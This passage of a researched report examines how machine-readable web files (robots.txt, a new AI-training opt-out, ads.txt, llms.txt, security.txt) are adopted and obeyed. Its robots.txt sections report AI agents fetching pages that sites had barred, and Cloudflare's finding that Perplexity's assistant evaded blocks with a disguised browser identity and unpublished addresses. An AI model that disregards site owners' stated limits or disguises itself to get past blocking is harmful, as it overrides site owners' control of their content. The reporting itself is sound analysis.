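Known Agents draws its figures from more than 5,000 websites and counts bots of every kind. Search engines make 22.8% of the bot visits it records, and tools that analyse sites' search rankings make another 19.7%. AI assistants account for only 3.8%, and ChatGPT-User for 3.3%, so a rate for all bots is weak evidence about the bots in dispute.

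The two companies' numbers may be compatible. If bots follow the rules on 98.5% of visits and ChatGPT-User committed all the violations, it would be breaking the rules on 45% of its own visits, close to TollBit's 42%. The true figure on Known Agents' sites is presumably lower, since other bots break the rules too. Known Agents sells software that writes robots.txt files automatically, so it benefits when the file appears to work.

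A third company, ScalePost, tracked about a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on more than 50 publishers' properties. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 0.15% of them were requests for robots.txt. The percentage is low because the crawlers fetch so many pages, and it does not by itself show that they ignore the file. It amounts to 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 a day for each property. The official specification lets a crawler rely on a stored copy of the file for up to a day, so a crawler that read it once a day and then fetched thousands of permitted pages would be complying fully.

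Cloudflare, whose network covers more than a fifth of web domains, mostly publishes figures on crawling volume. For example, GPTBot's share of AI crawling on its network grew from 4.7% in July 2024 to 11.7% a year later, according to PPC Land. These figures track which bots are growing, but not whether they have permission to crawl.

### OpenAI withdraws a promise

OpenAI used to tell site owners that they could control GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User through robots.txt. On 9 December 2025 it removed ChatGPT-User from that statement. Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, noticed the change. OpenAI now says of ChatGPT-User, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." The same policy covers fetches for custom GPTs.

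OpenAI's practice appears to have changed before its policy did. The new wording was in force for only 23 of the 92 days in the quarter for which TollBit reported 42%. If ChatGPT-User's traffic was steady, about 23% of its requests before the new wording would have gone to sites that barred it, even if every request after 9 December did too, which is impossible in practice. OpenAI's documentation promised compliance during that earlier period.

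Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt, for the same reason as OpenAI. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore the file too. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, obey robots.txt. In TollBit's caching test, Claude-User requested the file before opening the page.

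Whether a log records a violation therefore depends on whose definition one applies. Imagine a recipe site that bars every AI bot by name, and one line from its server's log:

```
14/Aug/2026 09:12:31  GET /recipes/plum-cake  200  ChatGPT-User/1.0
```

The log line shows that ChatGPT-User requested the plum cake recipe and received it. TollBit would count this as a bypass. OpenAI's current policy allows the request, but its policy of early December 2025 did not. If the name at the end of the line were Claude-User, the request would breach Anthropic's current policy.

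Suppose the site receives 1,000 AI requests for its recipes in a day: 700 from ChatGPT-User, 200 from Perplexity-User, 60 from Claude-User and 40 from GPTBot. TollBit would report 1,000 violations. Someone who held each company to its own current policy would report 100, counting only Claude-User and GPTBot. Each total correctly applies its own definition of a violation, so adherence can't be measured until the parties agree which requests robots.txt covers. Do Not Track had the same problem with the meaning of "tracking".

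### Is a fetch for a user a visit or a crawl?

OpenAI's case rests on a comparison with the web browser. When someone opens a recipe in Chrome, the browser downloads the page without checking robots.txt, and nobody objects. When the same person asks ChatGPT for the recipe, a program also downloads one page at one person's request. The 1994 agreement on robots.txt offers some support for this comparison, since it described robots as programs that visit many pages by following links. ChatGPT-User doesn't move through a site that way, and OpenAI states that it doesn't use this agent for automatic crawling.

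The official specification of 2022 gives less support to OpenAI's position, because it describes crawlers more broadly as automatic clients. ChatGPT-User is automatic because, although a person asks the question, the software usually chooses which sites to open and how many.

Publishers also reply that, unlike a browser, an assistant often doesn't bring them a reader who sees their advertisements and may subscribe. TollBit calculated in 2025 that AI applications made 135 live fetches for each visitor they sent to a publisher. The click-through rate from AI applications fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of that year to 0.27% by the end of it. The comparison with a browser is weakened further because ChatGPT reuses a page for half an hour across different users' accounts, while one person's browser doesn't keep a copy to show to other people.

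The browser argument is most convincing when a user pastes in a page's address and asks for help with it. The user has chosen the site, and may need the assistant because of a disability or because the page is in another language. The argument is much less convincing when someone asks for a plum cake recipe and the assistant reads eight recipes to write its own. Both requests look the same in the site's log, so a site owner cannot allow the first and refuse the second.

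Incentives help explain why OpenAI kept its promise for GPTBot and dropped it for ChatGPT-User. A missing page hardly changes a model trained on billions of others, but a user waiting for today's price or last night's score will notice a refusal at once. OpenAI changed the rule it had promised to follow, but ChatGPT-User still identifies itself when it fetches a page.

OpenAI does honour instructions that bar OAI-SearchBot, so sites that use them appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as navigational links. Search Engine Journal observes that a site barring both agents gives up visibility in exchange for a control that may not work.

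### The IETF's search for a common vocabulary

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, which followed the 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs, is trying to write a standard for stating how automated systems may use a page after fetching it. An ordinary robots.txt rule controls only the fetching, but a site might want search engines to fetch and link to its articles without wanting anyone to train a model on them.

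In May 2025 the group adopted a vocabulary proposed by Open Future, a European policy organisation, as its starting draft, according to Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026). The group was due to finish in August 2025. That September it moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

The IETF's AI Preferences group failed to reach consensus in its last call, the final stage of work on a document, when the chairs ask whether members agree that the text is ready. According to IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), by March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a minimum version, and the editors had removed the terms that caused the most trouble. One was a preference about content appearing in AI output. A proposal on this had looked promising at a meeting in Zurich but failed on closer examination.

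The other was search. Google and Bing now write answers as well as listing links, so members could not easily agree where search ends and AI use begins. They also worried that if a search engine indexed only sites that accepted AI training, few publishers could realistically refuse.

The group returned to both problems at a three-day meeting in April 2026, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). It preferred to define training broadly enough to cover AI models generally. It voted three to one to drop the word "verbatim" from the rule on search excerpts, so that translations could count as search. Publishers' representatives pressed for a category covering pages that an assistant retrieves to answer a question. Others objected that controlling what people do with published information goes against the bargain of the open web. Members also noted that a user could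 bypass a site's stated preferences by pasting its address into a chatbot.

Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the draft of 19 August, included two categories. Training means using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, which is narrower than the definition the April meeting had preferred. Search means selecting content and directing users to it, with a link and without generated summaries. A site that welcomes search but refuses training can express this as follows:

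```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

For each category, software that reads the line gets "allow", "disallow", or "unknown" if the site has stated nothing. When two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. Keller and Thomson let the recipient decide how to treat an unknown preference, and they state that the specification doesn't ensure that anyone follows a preference.

This draft would not have settled the argument over ChatGPT-User. An assistant that reads and summarises a page doesn't modify a model, and the definition of search excludes summaries, so the site's preference would be "unknown". *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site owners by AI観測ラボ, explains that by the end of October the latest draft distinguished a third use, in AI answers. Members were still arguing about that category in November.

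Some critics oppose the whole enterprise as well as its details. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet, because people depend on it to find, preserve and analyse what is online.

### Four companies choose a simpler signal

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a training opt-out that the working group had not adopted. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted the proposal the same day and reported that Anthropic was already building it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

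```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line looks like a crawler's name but stands for a purpose. The example site disallows AI training on everything except its press kit. Under the old system, a site owner had to name each company's crawler and add new ones as they appeared. Because Kelley's proposal uses only the existing syntax of robots.txt, many crawlers could read it without much new software.

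The proposal, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and its IETF page carries a notice that it has no formal standing. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that people submit more than 1,000 such drafts a year but argues that support from the largest companies could make this one the standard in practice. She also points out that the proposal lacks an equally simple way to answer "yes" to search and "no" to training, which the two companies that run almost the entire web search market could have backed but didn't.

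Microsoft has promised to honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and aims to honour the signal "in the coming months". Meta has made no commitment. At Google the signal will also keep a site's pages out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, so the same line will have different effects at different companies.

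Publishers' representatives objected. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on publishers' standards, complained that the companies had backed a draft before the IETF reviewed it, and that silence would count as permission to train. Paul Bannister of Raptive, the advertising company whose faulty software ignored GPC, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies hadn't promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or taking it from Common Crawl. Bannister's objection is more serious, since a site's text can still end up in a company's models even if the site blocks that company's crawler.

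Even so, the announcement fits the theory's account of a coordination problem better than anything in the history of Do Not Track. Each company knows that its main rivals have made the same promise, and each loses little by skipping some pages. The signal does not cover live retrieval, which is the use that companies and publishers disagree about most.

### From requests to blocking

Cloudflare based its August 2025 accusation against Perplexity on a test. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity's assistant about the sites. The assistant described the pages in detail. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared bots, it saw visits from what looked like Chrome on a Mac, using changing network addresses that Perplexity hadn't published. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared traffic made 3 to 6 million requests a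 day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that an assistant acting for a user isn't a crawler. OpenAI also makes the second argument, but it can't justify using a false name, because a company that believes its assistant is entitled to a page can request it openly. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, found that it read robots.txt and stopped, and cited it as an example of good conduct. Four months later, OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT would follow robots.txt.

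Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. It extended this approach in July 2026. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sort AI traffic by what it does. Search bots build an index for later questions, agents act for a person in real time, and training bots collect material for models. Cloudflare classes ChatGPT-User as an agent.

Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training bots, but not search bots, on pages that carry advertisements, for domains new to its service. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. If a customer blocks training, Cloudflare now also blocks crawlers that combine training with search, and it names Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot among them. Customers can choose other settings.

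If Cloudflare recognises a bot, the operator's reading of robots.txt no longer matters on those pages. Operators that ignored robots.txt used to risk mostly bad publicity. Now a bot that Cloudflare catches misusing content loses its verified status, and with it access to much of the web. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare's role resembles the one Internet Explorer played for P3P, except that Cloudflare can observe a bot's behaviour, whereas the browser checked only a string of codes.

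Blocking works best against bots that identify themselves, so stricter defaults give bots more reason to disguise themselves. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may cover only operators who can accept being identifiable. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that most sites can use only one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. Both companies sell defences, but their observations are consistent with the disguised visits that the university researchers found.

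Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce publishers' readership. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who barred AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The loss appeared in data on human browsing, so it wasn't just missing bot traffic. Publishers may therefore hesitate to punish a crawler by blocking it, which makes the threat of blocking less credible.

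### Europe gives the request some legal force

Under the EU's copyright directive, rightsholders can refuse text and data mining with a machine-readable notice, and a line in robots.txt is the obvious way to give one. Refusing in ordinary prose is riskier. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer whose picture had been downloaded in 2021 by LAION, a non-profit that compiles training data. The picture agency had prohibited automated downloads only in its written terms, and the court was not persuaded that software available in 2021 could have acted on them.

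The EU's AI Act builds on this right by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to have a policy for identifying and respecting such notices. Providers can use the July 2025 Code of Practice to show compliance. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as the IETF specified it, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. The early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. ByteDance, whose Bytespider disobeyed robots.txt in the experiments, was not an early signatory.

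The Act requires providers to respect opt-outs whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta must do so too and has to demonstrate this in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines greatly increase the loss in the earlier inequality. They have less effect on the chance of being caught, since a crawler's visit leaves a trace and the purchase of a data set doesn't. An earlier draft of the Code would have required signatories to enquire about data that others had collected, but the final text omits that measure.

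The Code's commitment concerns crawling to collect training material. On its most natural reading, it does not cover an assistant that opens one page to answer one question, so OpenAI could sign the Code and still exempt ChatGPT-User. There is no settled list of the other opt-outs that companies must recognise. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes how the IETF's slow progress left room for competing vocabularies. Cloudflare introduced its own categories in September 2025, and a group supported mainly by American publishers followed with a licensing format later that year.

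The United Kingdom has used competition law to go further on live answers. Its Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their work from AI features in search as well as from training. Google has nine months to comply and says it will offer the control worldwide, according to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*. Google had not offered that choice under any voluntary standard, though publishers fear they will lose visitors if they use it.

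### American courts treat it as a sign

US law has no equivalent of the European opt-out, so publishers have tried to enforce robots.txt under older laws. The media company Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, reasoning that robots.txt doesn't control access any more than a sign asking people to keep off the grass controls access to a lawn. The decision left Ziff Davis free to pursue its claim that OpenAI infringed its copyrights by copying its articles.

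An older ruling, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), had gone partly the other way. A court in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt could count as a technical measure where the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of websites, had promised to withhold pages that the file excluded. The file blocked access there because the archive's own servers enforced it, whereas nothing enforces it on an ordinary website.

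In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably isn't unauthorised access under computer-crime law, even after the owner has objected. LinkedIn later won on a contract claim because hiQ had accepted a user agreement that prohibited scraping. Contract law can therefore help sites that require visitors to accept terms, but the operator of a crawler that reads a public robots.txt file usually hasn't agreed to any.

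These rulings give publishers a legal reason to block bots rather than ask them to stay away. A login or a filter that refuses bots is much more like a lock than robots.txt is, so a company that gets past one is more exposed to a claim of circumvention. Courts still have to decide how far that protection extends when a page is open to any human visitor and an AI agent gets in by looking like one.

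## Scans of published files: ads.txt and llms.txt

Cloudflare's new defaults are too recent to show how a gatekeeper changes an industry's habits over several years, but advertising has a longer record. In 2017, ad buyers began enforcing ads.txt, a file that lists who may sell a site's advertising space, and researchers have scanned these files ever since. llms.txt, a guide to a website written for AI systems, is about as easy to publish, but no major AI company has committed to reading it.

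### Fake space in a real newspaper's name

In September 2017 the *Financial Times* searched for advertising slots offered under its name on ad exchanges, the automated markets where publishers auction slots while a page loads. It found fake display slots on ten exchanges and fake video slots on 15, although it sold no video advertising on exchanges. Digiday's *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing* reports that some 300 accounts were selling the fake slots, which the newspaper valued at £1 million a month.

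In domain spoofing, a seller tells an ad exchange that somebody is reading FT.com when the reader is on a worthless page or doesn't exist. Advertisers then pay a premium price for nothing. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that one operation, Methbot, impersonated more than 6,000 publishers and took in $5 million a day. Buyers had no way to look up which accounts were authorised to sell a publisher's ads.

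Suppose an imaginary newspaper, the Gazette, publishes this ads.txt file:

```
bigexchange.example, 4417, DIRECT
smallexchange.example, 8820, RESELLER
```

When a reader opens the Gazette's home page, BigExchange sends advertisers' buying software a bid request, a short message containing a description of the ad slot, the site's address, gazette.example, and the seller's account number, 4417. The software has only milliseconds to answer, so it has already downloaded the Gazette's ads.txt file. It finds account 4417 listed there under BigExchange and bids.

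A second request also names gazette.example but comes from account 9031, which isn't listed, so the software withholds its bid. If the fraudster uses 4417 instead, the check succeeds, but BigExchange pays the Gazette, which owns that account. If a third request names a newspaper with no ads.txt file, the software bids as it did before the standard existed.

### What made publishers adopt it

The IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, released ads.txt in May 2017. Three sets of scans cover the next two years. For *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures*, Olejnik requested the file from the 100,000 most visited sites every week from August 2017 to March 2018, and again in December 2018. Ben Kneen's *State of Ads.txt Adoption* covered 1,930 sites that sold advertising, drawn from the 10,000 most visited. Bashir and colleagues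 crawled the top 100,000 sites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, and used an automated browser to find out which of them sold advertising space by auction.

| Date | Sites checked | With an ads.txt file | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2017 | Top 100,000 | 0.1% | Olejnik |
| September 2017 | Top 10,000, ad sellers only | 12.8% | *State of Ads.txt Adoption* |
| 1 November 2017 | Top 10,000, ad sellers only | 44% | *State of Ads.txt Adoption* |
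| January 2018 | Top 100,000 | 12.7% | Bashir and colleagues |
| 29 March 2018 | Top 100,000 | 14.7% | Olejnik |
| April 2018 | Top 100,000, auction sellers only | 46.6% | Bashir and colleagues |
| April 2019 | Top 100,000 | 19.7% | Bashir and colleagues |
| April 2019 | Top 100,000, auction sellers only | 62.3% | Bashir and colleagues |

Among the top 100,000 sites, the share with an ads.txt file rose by more than 12 percentage points in the five months to January 2018 and by seven in the following 15 months. The launch in May 2017 can't explain the rapid rise that autumn, because more than two months after it only 101 of the 100,000 sites had a file, even though one takes just a few hours to write. Digiday's *Ads.txt, created to help publishers fight fraud, isn't being adopted by publishers* described coders who needed several layers of approval, often from people who knew little about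 advertising fraud. In a Twitter poll of about 100 people, 63% blamed slow adoption on a lack of understanding.

On 21 September 2017, Shodjai (2017), in *Working with the industry towards a fraud-free media supply chain*, promised that by the end of October Google's buying tool for advertisers would buy space on any site with an ads.txt file only from the sellers listed in that file. On 28 September, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *FT warns advertisers after identifying jaw-dropping levels of domain spoofing* (2017) and other outlets carried the *Financial Times* story about domain spoofing. By 12 October Google's crawler had found about 11,000 ads.txt files, although Kapoor (2017), in *Improving protections for publishers*, complained that only 252 of the 1,000 largest publishers on the audience-measurement firm comScore's list had one. Google switched on the filter across its advertising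 platforms on 8 November, and Bjorke (2017), in *Preventing unauthorized inventory*, reported more than 100,000 files by the end of the month.

The announcement and the fraud story came so close together that dates alone can't separate their effects. Other evidence points to Google. Digiday's *'It can be good to have a big stick'* quotes the head of Advelvet, a firm that helps publishers set prices, as saying that 20% of its publishers had a file before the announcement and all those who worked with it directly had one afterwards. Google also emailed publishers, urging them to update their files "in order to prevent impact to your earnings". In January 2018 the publisher of *The Sun* and *The Times* reported similar fraud, and over the next three months the share of top sites with a file rose by only about two points. This is weak evidence that the second scandal had little effect, because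 many of the publishers with most to lose had already acted.

The pressure on publishers didn't come only from Google. *Slate* published its file a few weeks before the announcement, and the advertising agency Digitas wrote in an open letter that it wouldn't buy from any publisher without one. Mobile apps later followed the same pattern. A manager at the app-advertising firm MoPub told the trade publication AdExchanger that when the Tech Lab extended the standard to apps in 2019, publishers waited to see whether buyers would enforce it. Once buyers began to do so, 40% of the top apps on MoPub's platform had a file.

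Under Google's first rule, publishers without a file could go on selling as before, but a publisher that listed its sellers could now expect a very large buyer to refuse any others. Google took harsher measures once files were common. In July 2018, Maurer (2018) announced an option to buy only from sites that had a file. According to AdExchanger's *Google Strengthens Ads.txt Enforcement*, that setting covered 15% of purchases through the tool a month later, and Google planned to make it the default by the end of the year.

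The latest figures for ads.txt depend heavily on which sites a scan includes. *Adoption of Supply Chain Transparency Standards in Europe* (Wakefield, 2025), a survey by the advertising industry's own trade body, found the file on at least 73% of 2,054 European news sites that carried advertisements. *The Accountability Gap* (2026) found valid files on only 15% of 44,176 sites. But it included any site that contacted a known advertising-technology company, and it counted Microsoft's analytics service, Clarity, as one, so many of the sites may never have auctioned advertising space. The European figure is the better guide to adoption among publishers who need the file.

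### Did buyers obey the files?

Bashir and colleagues opened pages on the sites that had ads.txt files, recorded the chain of companies that passed each advertisement along, and checked whether the sellers in the chain were on the site's list. The share of sites with no sales through unlisted sellers rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% a year later. Violations tended to occur later in the chain, after the first big exchange had resold the ad slot.

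This shows that unlisted companies became less likely to resell genuine space. It can't show how much counterfeit space remained, because a fake *Financial Times* slot never appears on the *Financial Times*' own pages. Bashir and colleagues wanted to test the exchanges by becoming publishers themselves, but every exchange they contacted required a site with millions of visitors a month.

At the end of October 2017, the *Financial Times* spent $500 on ad space offered under its name. It found that 24 of the 25 exchanges it had caught selling fake FT space in September had stopped, according to Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site*. The newspaper had named these exchanges publicly, so embarrassment may have influenced them as much as ads.txt did.

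Enforcement did not end spoofing. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *News UK discovers high levels of domain spoofing* (2018) reported that, two months after Google's filter went live, buyers were making 2.9 million bids an hour for fake *Sun* and *Times* space, worth about £700,000 a month. In April 2019 only 59% of the sites whose space passed through Google's exchange had an ads.txt file, so buyers who hadn't restricted themselves to listed space could still be fooled about sites without one.

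Fraud-detection company Pixalate (2025) found that 13% of web advertising traffic carrying data on the chain of sellers failed its checks in early 2025 because of unauthorised sellers. This is an upper estimate of dishonest selling of this kind, because Pixalate profits from concern about fraud and a seller may be unauthorised only because the publisher forgot to list it.

### Are the files true?

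A publisher that leaves out a genuine seller loses money as soon as buyers check, so it soon notices the mistake, but adding a seller that doesn't belong there costs nothing. Files therefore tend to grow. Between April 2018 and April 2019 the median file went from 25 valid lines to 40, and by April 2019 1% of publishers had at least 1,000 lines. The entertainment site arcamax.com had 3,617, and it's unlikely that anyone there had checked each one.

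Many early errors were harmless. Of 2,381 seller names in the files that Bashir and colleagues collected, 1,346 didn't correspond to any existing web domain. Some were misspellings, such as "rubicnproject.com" for the exchange Rubicon Project, and a misspelled line authorises nobody. Wakefield found that by 2025, 99.83% of lines in the European files were valid, but this tested only the format, so a line that misspelled the exchange's name could still pass.

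Testing whether an ads.txt line is true requires comparing it with another record. In 2019 the Tech Lab introduced sellers.json, a file in which each exchange lists the accounts it pays. The exchange labels each account as a publisher, an intermediary or both, and normally gives the owner's name, but may mark it as confidential. Wakefield matched about 79% of the valid European lines to an account in the named exchange's list.

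The least reliable part of ads.txt is the label DIRECT, which marks ad space sold through the site owner's own account. Buyers pay more for this space because they expect fewer middlemen. *The Accountability Gap* compared 1,757,362 DIRECT entries from 21,397 publishers with the lists of 84 exchanges and similar firms in March 2026. For 29% of the entries, the exchange listed the account as an intermediary's. For another 26%, the account number wasn't in the exchange's list.

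The intermediaries often write these lines. Themoneytizer, which sells ad space for small publishers, gives its customers a block of text that includes "smartadserver.com, 1097, DIRECT". The exchange lists account 1097 as Themoneytizer's and classes the company as an intermediary. Of the contradicted entries, 96.6% used an account number shared by at least six publishers, so individual publishers are unlikely to have misunderstood. Sixteen intermediaries' accounts appeared in more than half of the 8,095 files examined for templates.

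*The Accountability Gap* counts both groups in its total of 962,891 "contradictions", but only the 29% are clear cases. The missing numbers could be out of date, and Google marks 71% of its entries as confidential, which could hide some genuine accounts. Even the clear cases are milder than spoofing, because the advertisement still runs on the site the buyer chose, although the buyer paid extra for a direct route and got a middleman.

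Shared account numbers can do more damage. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq examined this practice in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022). For example, an exchange might vet a respectable sports site and give it an account. The site might then lend its account number to a disreputable site in return for a share of the income. The second site puts the number in its own ads.txt file, so the buyer's check succeeds, although the exchange has never approved that site. The only clue is that the exchange's list names a different owner. A buyer can't reject every such mismatch, because a newspaper group may legitimately use one account for all its titles.

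When unrelated sites share an account, industry insiders call it dark pooling. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, Vekaria and colleagues found 79,000 account numbers listed by more than one site, and by 70 sites on average. Some of these groups had a common owner, but many didn't, and 11% included at least one of the 669 misinformation sites in the study. Listing a number in ads.txt doesn't prove that a site uses the account, since anyone can copy a number into the file, so the researchers loaded the misinformation sites and searched the advertising traffic for the numbers. They confirmed 297 shared accounts on 38 exchanges.

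They also found ads for 55 reputable brands on these sites, including Nike and Microsoft. Sites in a dark pool were nearly 20% more likely than the other misinformation sites to carry these ads. This is a correlation, and better-run misinformation sites may be more likely both to join pools and to attract advertisers. Brands that replied to the researchers generally hadn't known where their ads were appearing, although several paid for a service meant to keep them off such sites.

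Ordinary sites had false entries too. In a matched comparison, 83% of misinformation sites and 65% of similarly popular sites listed at least one account number that was missing from the exchange's own list.

A publisher can also mislead buyers about its own advertising space. Adalytics alleged in *Does Forbes operate "made for advertising" pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* that Forbes ran advertisements from hundreds of major brands on a separate part of its site built to hold many advertisements. A list of authorised sellers doesn't protect buyers in this case, because the seller is genuine.

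Ads.txt made it much harder to make the kind of false claim that buyers' software could catch by comparing two account numbers. False claims that took a second comparison to catch lasted even after sellers.json made that comparison possible, because few of those who could make it had a reason to. Exchanges earn a fee on each ad slot and would have less to sell if they rejected every contradictory entry.

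### llms.txt, a file with few readers

The data scientist Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt in September 2024. A site's owner writes a short plain-text summary of the site with links to its most important pages, so that an AI system with limited room for text doesn't have to read the whole site. Common Crawl (2026) observes that the file "grants nothing and blocks nothing", so an AI company can decline to read it but can't violate it as a crawler can violate robots.txt.

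AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) found llms.txt on 1,129 of the 10,000 most visited sites (11.29%) on 25 November 2026, six more than on 19 November. PPC Land (2026) reports that Originality.ai, a company that checks content, tracks more than 3 million sites and saw the number with llms.txt rise from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026. The May 2026 figure is only about 1.2% of the sites tracked, so the file is much more common among the most visited sites.

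Few llms.txt files are read. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used logs from customers of Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings. About 28% of their domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests for the remaining 1,150 or so files, and software that audits sites for search rankings made 21.7%. OpenAI's GPTBot made 4.5% and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 0.8%.

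Stored copies and crawlers disguised as browsers distort other logs, but they can't explain why a file received no requests all month. A few systems may read the file without disclosing it, most likely coding assistants, which often need technical documentation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation, but they direct site owners to robots.txt for managing crawlers, and Google says llms.txt doesn't affect its search rankings. In May 2026 Google added an optional check for the file to Lighthouse, its website testing tool, but sites without the file don't fail it.

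Publishing a file changes little unless someone reads it. In an invented example, impostors sell £10,000 of fake ad space a month in a newspaper's name. If buyers who control half of all spending check ads.txt, the newspaper can stop about £5,000 of those sales by publishing a file, even if no other newspaper has one. The file stops none of them if no buyer checks, however many other newspapers publish one. In the earlier payoff inequality, the direct benefit stays at zero until a receiver commits to reading the file. llms.txt is still at that stage for most sites, so going from 11% to 50% of the top 10,000 wouldn't by itself change what any AI system does.

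Wider adoption of llms.txt could still persuade AI developers to start checking it. Some advertisers had put off enforcing ads.txt because they doubted that enough publishers had files, and Digiday reported in 2018 that wider adoption had resolved that doubt. But those advertisers were losing money to impostors. An AI agent that ignores llms.txt can usually find what it needs on the site's ordinary pages, so its developer gains much less by checking.

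### Who could be the buyer for AI?

To play the role Google plays in advertising, an organisation would need control over an AI provider's access to income and a check that software can run. Cloud platforms, app stores, large customers and insurers each have some of that control. We can only infer from the advertising case how they would use it.

Cloud platforms that resell other companies' models could decline to list any model whose developer has no working address for flaw reports. They could easily test an address by sending a dummy report every month and timing the reply. But cloud platforms, much like ad exchanges, lose revenue when they turn a supplier away, because the customer goes elsewhere. Some cloud companies also develop their own models, so a rival might see a refusal as an attempt to shut it out.

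An app store can remove a chatbot from millions of phones, but it can't control a provider's sales to businesses. Its operator must also be willing to use that power, and OpenAI didn't enforce robots.txt on the custom GPTs in its own store.

Large customers are the closest equivalent to the advertisers in the ads.txt case. A bank or hospital that relies on a model suffers if its provider ignores a report of a serious flaw, so it has a reason to ask about reporting channels before signing a contract. But a single bank has little influence over a big provider. Digitas's threat was effective because an agency buys for many advertisers at once. AI customers would need a similar way to act together, such as shared contract terms or purchasing software that runs the same test for all of them.

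Insurers have the best reason to care whether a statement is true, because they pay when it is false. An insurer could charge a provider less for taking part in an incident exchange, and could contest a claim if the provider had lied about taking part. This works only for providers that buy insurance, and the largest might prefer to bear their own losses.

All four could do more for protocols that outsiders can test, such as reporting endpoints, than for promises about training data.

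These gatekeepers would also have to be stricter than Google was at first. Google could start by checking only existing files, because an ads.txt file protects the publisher that posts it. By contrast, a provider that publishes a testable statement about itself mainly gives others a chance to prove it wrong. If customers penalised false statements but ignored missing ones, a careless provider would be safest publishing nothing.

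## Reporting channels for flaws and misuse: security.txt and the AI proposals

A cloud platform or a bank can test an AI provider's reporting address only if the provider has published one. Websites have a standard file for this, security.txt. Most AI model developers already run some kind of reporting channel, but many accept only certain kinds of flaw. Two projects from the summer of 2026 try to fill the gaps. FLARE-AI sends outsiders' reports to the companies concerned, and SAFE would collect companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

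### What a security.txt file contains

A researcher who finds a security hole in a website can try writing to "security@" followed by the site's domain. That old convention provides one email address and no information about how the company handles reports. Foudil and Shafranovich designed security.txt to provide both. If Alder, the imaginary AI provider, adopted it, the file might look like this:

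```
# Our security contacts
Contact: mailto:security@alder.example
Contact: tel:+1-201-555-0123
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
Preferred-Languages: en, fr
```

The first line is a comment for human readers. The contacts are listed in order of preference, so a researcher should try the email address before the telephone. Alder could also link to a page thanking people who have reported faults, or to its security job openings.

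A security.txt file covers only the domain where it sits, so a copy on alder.example doesn't apply to chat.alder.example. A company may extend it to its products, so Alder could use it for its model. But Foudil and Shafranovich meant it for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit. They advise against relying on it during a break-in, because an intruder who controls the website can change the contact address.

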